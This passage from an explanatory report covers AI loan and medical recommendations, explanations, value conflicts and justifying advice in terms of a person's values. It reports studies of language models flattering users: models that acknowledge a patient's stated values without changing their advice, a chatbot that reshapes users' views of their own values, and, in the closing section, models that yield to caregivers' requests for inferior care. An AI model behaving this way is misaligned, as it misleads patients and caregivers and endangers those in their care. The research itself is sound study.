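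| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | Partly, since it gives no amounts | Partly, with an agency to complain to |

### Whether explanations make a refusal seem fairer

None of these laws requires a lender to suggest attainable changes, but a lender may want to if it makes people less resentful. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera asked 138 people to imagine that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had refused them a loan. About half had applied for a bank loan in real life.

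Each participant read five letters in random order. One gave no reason. Two gave a reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The other two said that the applicant would have a higher chance of approval in future if their income were 10 per cent higher or the loan 10 per cent smaller. After each letter, participants rated the decision and the bank on scales from 1 to 5. The averages below come from the study's statistical models.

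| | No reason | Reason | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could act on the explanation | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| The decision was fair | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| The bank explained itself properly | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| The procedure was fair | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| The bank is attractive | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

A suggested change therefore made the refusal seem fairer, but most of the improvement came from giving any reason at all. The rest may not be due to actionability. Langer and Valera point out that the suggestions also gave more detail about how the system worked, so people may have seen the refusal as fairer because they understood the system better.

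The researchers had expected people to respond better to the suggestion of a smaller loan than to the suggestion of a higher income. People rated the smaller loan 0.39 points easier to act on, but they did not rate the decision as significantly fairer, and they found the bank 0.20 points less attractive. Langer and Valera suggest that people had imagined needing the original amount for a reason.

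Ratings of the procedure rose when the bank gave a reason. This is slightly worrying because one of the questions behind those ratings was whether the bank's procedures had been free of bias, and none of the letters contained any evidence about that. A lender with a biased model could presumably get the same benefit. No letter offered an appeal, so the experiment can't show whether people would find a refusal fairer if they could contest it, or whether helpful advice makes them less likely to complain. The participants also had nothing at stake. Langer and Valera think the effects might be stronger for real applicants, but warn that someone who follows the advice and is refused again may react particularly badly.

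### Whether the right is empty without a remedy

Giving people an explanation for contesting a decision seems pointless if they have no way to contest it. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), comes close to this view, arguing that a right to explanation is meaningful only as far as people can use the information. BEUC therefore wants official guidelines for Article 86 to set out two steps, in which a person first gets an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach of the Act, complains to the supervisory authority.

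CK's case supports the argument, because she had trouble enforcing even the right to an explanation. The EU court ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had decided in her favour, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

But an explanation can be useful without a formal remedy. Nora could still apply to another lender or pay off a debt. An explanation can also show her that she has no case, so she doesn't waste time bringing one. BEUC cites another ruling of the EU court, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the court held that people need enough information to decide whether there is any point in going to court.

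A second reply is that people other than the applicant can use explanations. A judge can use one to test whether a lender followed its own rules. An adviser at a debt charity who sees 30 letters from the same lender, all citing missed payments that the applicants deny, may spot a fault in the lender's name matching that no single applicant could detect. BEUC adds that explanations would lead to better-targeted complaints, and that the prospect of scrutiny discourages companies from using discriminatory criteria.

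Regulators have sources of information besides applicants' letters. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies within its remit to explain their systems, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the supervisory authorities. Applicants' letters still help regulators decide where to look.

The second reply shows that an explanation can be worth something even if its recipient has no remedy. Remedies still matter, because the judge, the adviser and the regulator are useful only if one of them can make the lender do something. Even then, Nora may not benefit, since a regulator could fine her lender and get the matching fault repaired while her own refusal stands.

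Nora would need the explanation even if she were given a human review. A reviewer who opened her file would see a missed payment and no sign that the record was wrong. Only Nora knows that the payment isn't hers, and she has no reason to mention it unless someone tells her that it counted against her.

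## How value conflicts stop people acting on a recommendation

Nora would dispute the missed payment as soon as she heard about it, because she can clear her record without giving up anything she cares about. Evan turns down the evening work because his values conflict, and more information about the lender's model would not resolve that conflict.

### Values and conflicts between them

Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that accounts for the values of the people the technology affects. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life, such as children, friendship, good science or morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) later kept this definition but focused on ethics and morality. The broader sense suits explanations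 better because people can reject a recommendation over something that has little to do with morality, such as an evening walk.

In psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory of basic values, values are goals that apply across many situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern particular actions (Schwartz, 2022). Evan's dislike of bar work is an attitude, but his concern for his family is a value because it also affects where he lives and how he spends his money. People rank their values, and the ranking guides them when an action serves one value at the expense of another.

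The theory identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with two main oppositions:

- Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

Hedonism, the tenth value, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. A chatbot's recommendation to take a job abroad may fit someone's wish for independence but conflict with their wish for security.

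*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines conflict more formally. Two values conflict, relative to an action and a situation, if the action promotes one and sets back the other. Someone who cares about both thrift and quality faces a conflict when choosing between a flimsy table for $100 and a sturdy one for $200. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, the conflict disappears, though the buyer's values haven't changed. A few pairs of values conflict in every situation, such as support for a free market and support for a regulated one.

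Evan's conflict resembles the one about the tables. If his sister could sit with their father in the evenings, a second job would no longer mean leaving him alone. Both texts on value sensitive design advise designers to treat such conflicts as constraints on the range of possible designs rather than as either/or choices. The same advice applies to explanations. For example, the smaller loan might meet both of Evan's concerns.

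### Four kinds of value conflict

Friedman and colleagues use the term "value tensions" for conflicts within a person, between people, and between a person and a group or institution. All of these can arise over an AI recommendation. Explaining the recommendation can cause a further kind of conflict, because people may object to the reasons behind it.

| Kind of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's objective against the recipient's values | A system favours intensive treatment, and the patient would rather avoid side effects |
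| Two values within one recipient | Evan wants the loan for a training course and also wants to be at home with his father |
| The recipient against a third party or an employer | A doctor wants to start a treatment now, but her clinic earns more if she refers the patient to a specialist |
| Agreement with the decision but not with its reasons | A loan officer would refuse an applicant because of his income, then learns that the model also counted his race against him |

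When one system serves many people, it is hard to make its objective match everyone's values. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose preferences differ, so a single recommender cannot match both.

Medical language models may have such built-in leanings. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, each with either one of 12 statements of a patient's preferences or none. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A patient who stated no preferences would therefore get different advice depending on which model the hospital used.

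When patients stated their values, the models acknowledged them every time but changed their ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. A small average change may be appropriate, because some statements, such as a wish to make one's own decisions, don't call for gentler or more aggressive treatment. More worryingly, when a statement did imply a direction, Gemini moved that way only 62.5 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 always did. This was a pilot with two cases and one run of each combination, and no clinician checked the models' ratings of themselves. Still, a patient could easily read that a model had considered her wish to avoid side effects, even though its recommendation hadn't changed.

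Evan's conflict is different because he holds both of the conflicting values. A system with a perfect model of his values could search for options that serve both, but if there were none, he would still have to choose.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the doctor in the table, whose patient is a 67-year-old with heart failure. An AI system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26 per cent. The doctor refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If insurers pay the clinic for each visit, the referral brings in money and nobody loses money if treatment starts late. If insurers pay for results, the clinic has a reason to start the drug promptly. The doctor's values and the medical evidence can be the same in both clinics.

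The loan officer agrees with the model's recommendation, so her objection to its reasons is easy to miss. She may still refuse to sign a letter that relies on the applicant's race, or sign it and stop using the system.

### A test for value conflict

People without a value conflict may still not act on a recommendation, because they doubt that it would work, cannot carry it out or lack the authority. To tell these obstacles from a value conflict, it helps to ask whether the person would act if convinced that the recommendation achieves its stated aim and that they could carry it out. If so, the obstacle was one of those three; if not, it is a value conflict. Evan would still say no if he had a job offer and were certain that $42,000 would get him the loan. So would the patient in the biopsy calculation who declines the procedure even at a 90 per cent risk of disease.

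Singh, Gupta and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations into five types, so that a system can learn something different from each. Their scheme grew out of work at a company that helps to manage chronic disease, and they have yet to report tests of it. Applying the question to their examples gives these results:

| Type of override | Example | Obstacle according to the test |
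|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the doctor he isn't taking his medicine, which the record doesn't show | Disbelief, with good reason |
| Judgement | The patient's potassium level makes an experienced doctor reject the drug | Disbelief, with good reason |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient until next week | Inability, for now |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Lack of authority |
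| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug | Inability |

None of these examples is a value conflict, although the "judgement" type could easily include some. For example, two doctors may agree about what a drug does but disagree about whether the benefit is worth the side effects. A system that treated disagreements about facts and about values alike would learn incorrectly from one of them.

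Singh, Gupta and colleagues worry that a system that learns from overrides could make a similar mistake. If 35 of 50 doctors override a correct recommendation because they are unsure of their skills, the system may treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. Conversely, a lender could wrongly assume that applicants who ignore its advice haven't understood it, and send them longer explanations.

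The test works only if the stated aim is narrow, such as getting a loan or staying out of hospital. If a chatbot's advice aims at "a better life", anyone convinced that the advice would work has already accepted that it fits their values, so the test could never detect a conflict. A "no" also doesn't show that the conflict is the only obstacle, since Evan could doubt the threshold as well. And the test misses conflicts that don't stop people acting, as when the loan officer signs the refusal but resents the model's reasons.

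### When a patient cites cost or a professional cites liability

Suppose a patient says that a recommended drug costs too much. She may not have the money, which is inability. She may doubt that the drug works well enough to justify the price, which is disbelief. Or she may have the money and believe the drug is worth the price, but prefer to spend the money on her grandson's school trip, which is a conflict between two of her values.

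Asking whether she would take the drug if it were free does not help much, because a free drug removes all three obstacles. A better test is to keep the price and ask whether she would buy the drug if she were sure it worked and had enough in the bank to pay for it. Even then, the boundary between being unwilling and being unable to pay is blurred. A patient who could pay only by leaving her home unheated technically has a choice, but it seems more accurate to say that she can't afford the drug.

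A cheaper drug or a subsidy would help the patient who has no money, while better evidence might persuade the doubter. The grandmother may need neither, if she has understood the benefit and made up her mind. Basu included sensitivity to cost among the six kinds of values in the experiment, but a patient who mentions cost may mean only that she can't afford the drug.

Liability is an equally ambiguous reason. A nurse practitioner who refers a heart patient to a specialist "because of liability" may think the recommended drug is dangerous for this patient, or may not trust his own ability to start it safely. In Singh, Gupta and colleagues' example, he accepts the evidence but has never started the treatment alone. Training or a supervisor's help would probably change what he does, so the obstacle is inability.

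Suppose he has the skill, the authority and full confidence that the drug would help, but still refers the patient because he doesn't want his name on the prescription if something goes wrong. This is a value conflict between his own security and the patient's welfare. He can be rational and well informed and still face it, because even a drug that works on average will be followed by some bad outcomes, and he could face a complaint about one of them. More evidence that the drug works on average would not remove that risk, but a clear promise of legal support from his employer might.

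### Refusal, delay and partial compliance

Open refusal is the easiest response to recognise. The person who made the recommendation can at least see that something is wrong and ask what it is.

Delay is harder to spot. The doctor who refers her patient to a cardiologist has not rejected the drug, and the referral may look reasonable in the record, but the patient goes without treatment in the meantime. Delay can also be a sensible way to handle a conflict. Schwartz observes that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, not in a single act. If Evan's sister is moving back in the spring, he can put off the second job until then without giving up either aim.

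Partial compliance means following some of a recommendation, or a weaker version of it. It is more likely to be worthwhile when the benefit grows gradually than when it comes only at a threshold. Someone who does half of the recommended exercise will probably get some of the benefit. But if Evan takes a Saturday job and raises his income to $38,000, which is below the lender's threshold, he gives up his Saturdays and the lender still refuses him. An explanation of a decision with a threshold should warn people that falling short of it will not change the decision.

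Partial compliance also reveals more than refusal. Singh, Gupta and colleagues point out that a clinician who modifies a recommendation shows which action she prefers, whereas rejecting it may show only that she didn't want the original. If Evan takes the Saturday job, the lender can infer that he objects to working evenings, not to extra work in general.

### Avoiding the explanation

People can also avoid a conflict by not looking at the explanation that would reveal it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender issuing real loans of $10,000. An AI model rated one of two unemployed borrowers as a higher risk, and participants could follow the model and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. The study's public registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), lists a planned sample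 of 2,500 people.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes a study in which half of the participants would get a fixed bonus and the other half would get a bonus that depended on repayment. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the model's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. About 80 per cent chose to see the rating, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation.

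People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than people with a fixed bonus to look at the rating, and less likely to look at the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to the possible use of race and gender, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often. This gap almost vanished in another version, where Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even.

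Participants who learned from the explanations that the model penalised non-white or female borrowers were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override it, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research. They objected to the basis of the rating and had no new reason to think the loan would be repaid, which makes this the best experimental example of people rejecting a recommendation because of the reasons behind it.

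Chan describes the avoidance as consistent with wilful ignorance. A participant who wanted the bonus and also wanted to treat borrowers fairly could keep the money and a clear conscience by not looking. In a later part of the experiment, participants could pay a small sum to cut someone else's bonus, and they also punished people who had chosen not to find out.

Wilful ignorance explains only part of the behaviour, though. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and the type of bonus changed that share by about 10 points. Most of those who skipped it would probably have done so whatever their bonus, perhaps because they expected the explanation to be dull or useless.

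A second experiment shows how people can undervalue an explanation without a conflict over fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. A model had rated the borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full time for a professional certificate.

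This news made the explanation more useful, because participants now knew that the model had misread the gap and could give the rating less weight if the gap was behind it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the researchers guided people through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7 per cent. An unread explanation is therefore weak evidence of a value conflict unless researchers can show that people avoid one particular kind of content, as in the comparison with phone numbers.

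When a lender puts explanations behind a button, the loan officers with the most to gain from a biased recommendation may be the least likely to press it. A lender that wants its officers to notice discrimination would probably do better to show the explanation automatically.

### Where users and builders of recommender systems disagreed

Conflicts can also arise between people who name the same values. In 2021, before chatbots became common sources of advice, Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of a Chinese platform that recommends restaurants, shops and other local services (*Practitioners Versus Users*, 2022). Both groups cared about the same five values but often meant different things by them.

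| Value | What practitioners emphasised | What users emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Clicks and purchases, with variety second | Whether the list felt right, and often whether it offered anything new |
| Privacy | Getting consent and removing names from data | For some, not having the system guess their income or other traits |
| Transparency | Short labels such as "delicious and hygienic" | Reasons when something goes wrong; many had not noticed the labels |
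| Fairness | Similar exposure for similar products, and equally good information for all users | Paying the same price as other customers, and no paid promotion |
| Trustworthiness | Checks on merchants and fake reviews | No bad surprises, since one could outweigh many good recommendations |

Acting on one group's idea of a value could violate the other's. For example, practitioners gave less popular merchants extra exposure to be fair to them, but a user who saw an unfamiliar restaurant near the top of the list could think it had paid to be there, which she considered unfair.

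Some users responded by ignoring the recommendations. One, a professor, said the system kept suggesting things that went against her interests, so "currently I seldom depend on it". Another user accepted the recommendations but disliked being labelled, and didn't want an explanation to reveal what the system had inferred about him, even if it used those inferences. A more complete explanation could make matters worse for users like him.

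The study covered one platform, and its users were between 20 and 40 years old. Several said the stakes were too low for them to care how the system worked, which a patient or loan applicant would be unlikely to say. The interviews therefore show how the two groups' ideas differed, but not how common such disagreements are.

Measuring what users want more accurately would settle only some of these conflicts. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask what a system should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and that person asks for dieting videos. Granting the request could damage the person's health, but refusing it would override their choice, and they may well care about both.

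### Whether "values" are an excuse

People may cite values because it sounds better than admitting that they distrust a system or can't be bothered. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) offers some support for this. It asked people to keep a diary of "misaligned" interactions with AI, a term it left deliberately broad, and many participants recorded cases in which the model had simply failed at a task, so a complaint about alignment can actually be about competence.

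In the recommender interviews, values and distrust were hard to separate. One student became "highly distrustful" after learning that advertisers' money might influence the list. By the test above, this is disbelief, because he would presumably use a list he knew reflected his interests. But he doubted the platform's motives rather than its technical ability, so he would have needed evidence about who had paid for what, not figures on the accuracy of its predictions.

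Schwartz's theory partly supports the sceptic too. People rarely think about their values in everyday decisions, so someone who declines a recommendation out of habit may later sincerely cite a value as the reason. But Schwartz adds that people become aware of their values when an action would serve one and harm another. Their stated reasons may therefore be more reliable in cases like Evan's than in routine choices.

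Friedman and colleagues recommend that interviewers ask "Why?" more than once. They imagine an older person who objects to a video system that would let relatives check on them. The person first answers that they would let relatives know somebody is visiting, but not who. Asked why again, they say the visitor might be a new friend, which is none of the family's business. These answers reveal a concern for privacy and suggest that a system could report a visitor without showing a face. But repeated questions could also prompt people to invent better excuses, so their answers are worth checking against what they do.

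Value conflict, distrust and inertia predict different responses when somebody changes one feature of the situation at a time.

| Change | If the obstacle is a value conflict | If it is distrust | If it is inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the recommendation works | Little effect | More people act | Little effect |
| Less effort needed to carry it out | Little effect | Little effect | More people act |
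| A different route to the same aim that avoids the conflict | More people act | Little effect | Little effect |

Chan's comparison with phone numbers works similarly. It removed the morally sensitive content but kept the task and the effort of reading an explanation much the same. If the people with a bonus at stake had merely been lazier, they should have skipped the phone-number explanations just as readily.

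The lender could apply the last row of the table to Evan's case by offering him a smaller loan at his present salary. If he accepts, his father was probably the real reason he turned down the evening work. If he finds a new objection to each option, inertia becomes more likely, although he might have several conflicts or no longer want the loan. Consistency is another clue, because values apply across situations. Someone who rejects a health app over privacy but shares the same data with a supermarket for a discount may have a different reason for rejecting the app.

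A doctor who mistakes a patient's value conflict for distrust will keep presenting evidence he already believes, and he may feel harassed. If she instead mistakes distrust for a value conflict, she may respectfully drop the subject, and the patient will go without a treatment he would have wanted if he had seen the evidence.

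## Showing how a recommendation fits a person's values

A patient may believe that a treatment works but hesitate because of what he would have to give up. He needs to know whether the treatment suits his priorities. A justification to the recipient explains how well a recommendation fits the recipient's own values, rather than how the model works. If the treatment fits his values poorly, an honest justification will help him decline it.

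Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that medical AI should justify its recommendations in terms of the patient's values, and that transparent algorithms are no substitute. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and hopes to survive until her granddaughter's birth in about six months. An algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, but her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy would suit her better. Bob can't tell her why the algorithm recommends palliative care. He knows only that it aims for the most quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure that multiplies time alive by quality of life, and that its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement. He still recommends palliative care.

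Some illustrative numbers show how QALYs can miss what Alice wants.

| | Time alive | Quality of life (0 to 1) | Quality-adjusted months | Alive at the birth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 4 months | 0.6 | 2.4 | No |
| Chemotherapy | 8 months | 0.25 | 2.0 | Yes |

Palliative care scores higher, although only chemotherapy would let her meet her granddaughter.

### The argument and its premises

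The argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors ought to be able to justify a treatment decision to the patient.
2. They can do this only if the decision fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does.
3. An unexplained recommendation does not show the patient whether it fits.
4. An account of how the algorithm reached the recommendation usually doesn't show this either.
5. Medical AI should therefore help doctors and patients link recommendations to the patient's values, and transparency alone is not enough.

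A recommendation should fit a patient's values partly because their welfare depends on it. In one example, Hal and Sal are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them another six months, with a lot of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and isn't waiting for anything, while Sal's daughter will give birth in six months and Sal wants to be there. The treatment would have the same medical effects on both, but probably only Sal would be better off with it. When every option fits a patient's values badly, the right one is whichever fits best, according to Muralidharan and colleagues, so justifying it may require admitting that it is still a poor choice.

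The main argument for showing patients how a treatment fits their values is autonomy. A doctor might choose a treatment without discussing it and tell his patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years". Even if he is right about what suits her and she has good reason to believe him, Muralidharan and colleagues find this authoritarian, because he has taken over a decision about her body. She therefore needs to be able to follow why the treatment fits her values, as well as have good evidence that it does. The same would apply to a machine that had an excellent record of matching treatments to patients but gave her no reasons for its recommendation.

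Some patients would rather leave the choice to a doctor they trust. This is consistent with the argument that patients are morally entitled to understand how a recommendation fits their values, because people can waive an entitlement. The doctor was wrong to assume that the patient had waived hers.

Bob knows that the algorithm maximises QALYs and that Alice wants to live until the birth, but he can't tell from this whether to overrule it. The algorithm might have recommended palliative care because of signs that chemotherapy would make her suffer more than she could bear, or that she would die before the birth even with treatment. In either case, palliative care could suit her. Bob can't rule this out, so he is guessing on her behalf whether he follows the algorithm or ignores it. If he ignores it, he also loses the benefit of a tool that does better than he does on average.

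Showing how the algorithm reached its recommendation might not help. Suppose LIME, a feature attribution method, shows that a recommendation of palliative care for Hal depended heavily on his playing badminton, because badminton and palliative care happened to go together in the training data. The explanation is faithful, but Hal can't tell whether badminton stands in for something medically important. He might reject the recommendation because the reason looks silly, and go through chemotherapy that makes him worse off. It would help him more to hear that chemotherapy causes nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would accept these for six more months of life. Hal loves food, and he agrees that the extra months wouldn't be worth the side effects.

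### Asking about values before recommending

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), McDougall proposed value-flexible AI, which would rank treatments by the outcomes each patient says matter most. The article discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. Such a ranking depends on how much weight longer life gets against comfort, and McDougall warned that fixed and hidden value judgements could make medicine more paternalistic again.

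Muralidharan and colleagues think value flexibility is important but insufficient, because milestones such as a grandchild's birth are hard to program in. A questionnaire that covered every possibility would be too long for a sick person to complete, and a short standard one would miss what is unusual about each patient. The answers can also go out of date. A patient who did not want six more months of suffering may change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

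A milestone is easy to include in the calculation. In the table above, adding a bonus of more than 0.4 quality-adjusted months for being alive at month six would make chemotherapy the better choice. Knowing which of many possible events to ask about is harder. Language models have made this easier, since Alice can now mention her granddaughter in her own words. But a system may acknowledge her wish without changing its recommendation much, like the models in Basu's experiment.

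*Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model* (Liu and Xiao, 2023) describes a working prototype that recommends breast cancer treatments. Liu and Xiao listed 29 values, such as appearance, pain, cost and treatment duration, and searched the medical literature for papers that connected them to treatments. They found 341 papers, read 100, and turned the findings into rules. For example, a wish to become pregnant later counts in favour of endocrine therapy and against chemotherapy. The system starts with value weights typical of the patient's occupation, which she can adjust, and adds up the rules that apply to her. She and her doctor can also move a slider that sets how much her values count relative to the clinical evidence. The system then shows them a ranking of treatments with the arguments behind it.

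Liu and Xiao demonstrate the system on two patients with identical clinical data. Lisa, a performer, cares about her appearance, wants children and has little time for hospital visits. Mata, an assembly worker, wants the best possible recovery and worries about complications, pain and cost. Lisa's wishes can conflict, because the rules favour endocrine therapy for fertility and appearance but chemotherapy for a short treatment.

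To test the prototype, Liu and Xiao divided 90 patients into three equal groups. Doctors treated one group in the usual way, one with a system based only on clinical guidelines, and one with the system that included values.

| | Usual care | Guidelines only | Guidelines and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient satisfaction, first survey (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Patient satisfaction, second survey | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
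| Results met or exceeded expectations, second survey | 70% | 76% | 86% |

These results are encouraging but weak. With 30 patients in each group, the difference between the two systems in the last row is three people. Liu and Xiao report neither random assignment nor a test of statistical significance. Satisfaction can also be a misleading measure, as it was in the pension experiment. The system with values changed both the recommendation and the reasons patients saw, so the study can't show which mattered.

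None of the 29 values is an event on a particular date, so no rule would use Alice's wish. Some of the published rules also seem reversed. One counts against endocrine therapy for patients over 65 who worry about risk, but cites a finding that the therapy is a low-risk option for people with limited life expectancy. Another counts against hormone therapy for postmenopausal patients who value survival, but cites a finding that the therapy can reduce mortality. These may be errors made in preparing the table, but a patient who saw such an argument on the screen, with a weight and a source, could not easily notice the mistake.

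### Adding the justification afterwards

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical alternative called Justifiable AI. One system makes the recommendation, and a language model then writes one or more arguments for it, stating the facts and values each one depends on. The doctor checks the facts and the patient checks the values. The system needs only a rough outline of the patient's values in advance, because she can correct it when she reads the argument.

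For Alice, the language model might write that chemotherapy is not the best option because it would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce her quality of life. She can answer that she wants the six months and will put up with the discomfort. Bob sees that the argument therefore fails, and she has chemotherapy. The justification was useful even though she rejected the recommendation, because it showed her what she would have to care about to accept it.

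The language model does not have to describe how the recommending system worked. Muralidharan and colleagues take this idea from a program that classifies photographs of birds. The program justifies labeling a bird a western grebe by listing visible features that fit the species, whether or not its classifier relied on them.

This freedom could be dangerous for Alice. Suppose the recommending system had detected signs that she would not live until the birth even with chemotherapy. A language model without access to those signs might write that chemotherapy would give her six months, the average in the medical literature. Bob would check the figure against the same literature and find nothing wrong. Alice would then choose chemotherapy, suffer its side effects and die before the birth.

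A justification therefore has to treat values and forecasts differently. It can appeal to Hal's love of food even if the algorithm never used that information, because Hal can judge for himself whether he loves food. But he can't check how long he would live with each treatment, so any claim about survival has to match the best available forecast, which includes anything the recommending system has learned that his doctor doesn't know.

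Muralidharan and colleagues consider the objection that Hal would feel alienated from a recommendation that depended on badminton. They reply that it would be irrational to reject a decision supported by good reasons just because a machine reached it for bad ones. People who condemn slavery don't change their minds when they meet someone who condemns it for bad reasons. They add that withholding irrelevant and distracting information is not paternalistic.

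The reply works if Hal and his doctor can establish without the algorithm that palliative care is better for him, but then the algorithm has contributed little more than a suggestion. If they are relying on its good record, the role of badminton matters because it gives them a reason to ask whether that record holds for patients like Hal. They would then need both the justification and the faithful explanation. Muralidharan and colleagues leave open whether justifications should replace transparency or supplement it.

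### Leaving the justification to the doctor

Perhaps no second system is necessary, since Bob can ask Alice what she cares about and explain how each treatment would serve it. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, offer a five-part guide to such conversations:

1. The clinician considers questions about the AI tool before using it.
2. Clinician and patient check that they understand the illness in the same way.
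3. They discuss what matters most to the patient.
4. They go through all the suitable options, with their risks and benefits.
5. They choose the option that best fits the patient's values.

Macri and Roberts had not yet tried the guide in practice, but a conversation like this would probably have brought up Alice's granddaughter within minutes. The conversation would not tell Bob what the algorithm had detected, so he would also need its forecasts of how long Alice would live and how she would feel with each treatment. He could then supply the rest of the justification himself.

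Muralidharan and colleagues give two replies to the suggestion that AI should stick to medical facts. The first is that systems such as Watson already make recommendations that trade longer life against comfort, and developers are unlikely to stop. The second is that even a purely factual output would need some justification, because somebody should understand why it is right. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a doctor with good forecasts would need a machine to explain how a treatment fits a patient's values. The case for Justifiable AI is stronger where doctors have no time to discuss this with patients, or where someone asks a chatbot for advice at home.

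### When a model describes a person's values

A chatbot needs an estimate of a user's values to relate its advice to them. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied how people react to a model's account of their values. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a chatbot called Day for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average. Day's instructions were to act like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants also answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how well each statement described them. A model predicted their answers from the chats. In long interviews, participants compared these predictions with their own answers and read the model's reasons.

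The predictions matched people's answers exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. But two numbers picked at random from 1 to 6 would be within one point of each other 44 per cent of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and 5 preferred the model's. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

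Some people changed their view of themselves after reading the model's reasons. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country a 5, but the model predicted a 2 because he had never talked about it. After reading this, he said, "this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat his response as automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine. Others were harder to persuade, including one who laughed when the model cited a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch as evidence that he did not care about being wealthy.

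A change of mind may also be an improvement. One woman realized she had misread some questions about leadership. Another had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, but thought the model's prediction of 2 was fair once she considered how little she did about it. In such cases, an interviewer would struggle to tell whether participants had learned something about themselves or had just deferred to the model, and the participants might not know either.

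These reactions show a gap in the argument for justification. Suppose a chatbot persuades Alice that she has always cared most about comfort, then shows her that palliative care provides it. The recommendation passes both tests, because it fits her stated values and she can see that it does, but the system has adjusted those values to suit its recommendation. The argument should also require that the patient would have recognised these values as her own without the system's persuasion.

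Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system appears caring and understanding in order to steer people or extract information from them. Day had no such hidden aim, and the warning is based on participants' fears rather than their experiences. The sample was small and young, and the study measured how people judged the model's account, not whether it was true.

It is possible to doubt stated values too much. Yun and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory partly because the values it describes stay fairly stable through life. Preferences about particular treatments change much faster. Alice's concern for her family could stay the same for decades, but news of a pregnancy could quickly reverse her view of chemotherapy. A system that stores people's preferences should therefore ask about them again shortly before a decision.

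### When a model gives in to the person asking

A chatbot can also give worse answers by going along with whatever its user wants, which researchers call sycophancy. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested for it in conversations about patients who depend on someone else: older people, children and animals. They used clinical guidelines and professional reference works to write 450 cases, each with a recommended action and an inferior one.

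A language model played the caregiver for up to five turns, under 13 conditions. In the neutral condition, the caregiver only asked questions. In others, the caregiver asked for the inferior action, adopted one of five speaking styles, or did both. Each style stressed one of the following: beliefs about what responsible care means, practical limits, fear and guilt, knowledge of the patient, or a wish for reassurance. In the remaining condition, the caregiver asked for the recommended action. Another language model judged whether the advice was appropriate.

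All the models except the small Qwen 3 8B gave appropriate advice in at least 88 per cent of cases when they first answered a neutral question. The table shows how often each model gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn, counting only the cases it first got right.

| Model | Neutral | Style only | Request for inferior care | Style and request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
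| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% |
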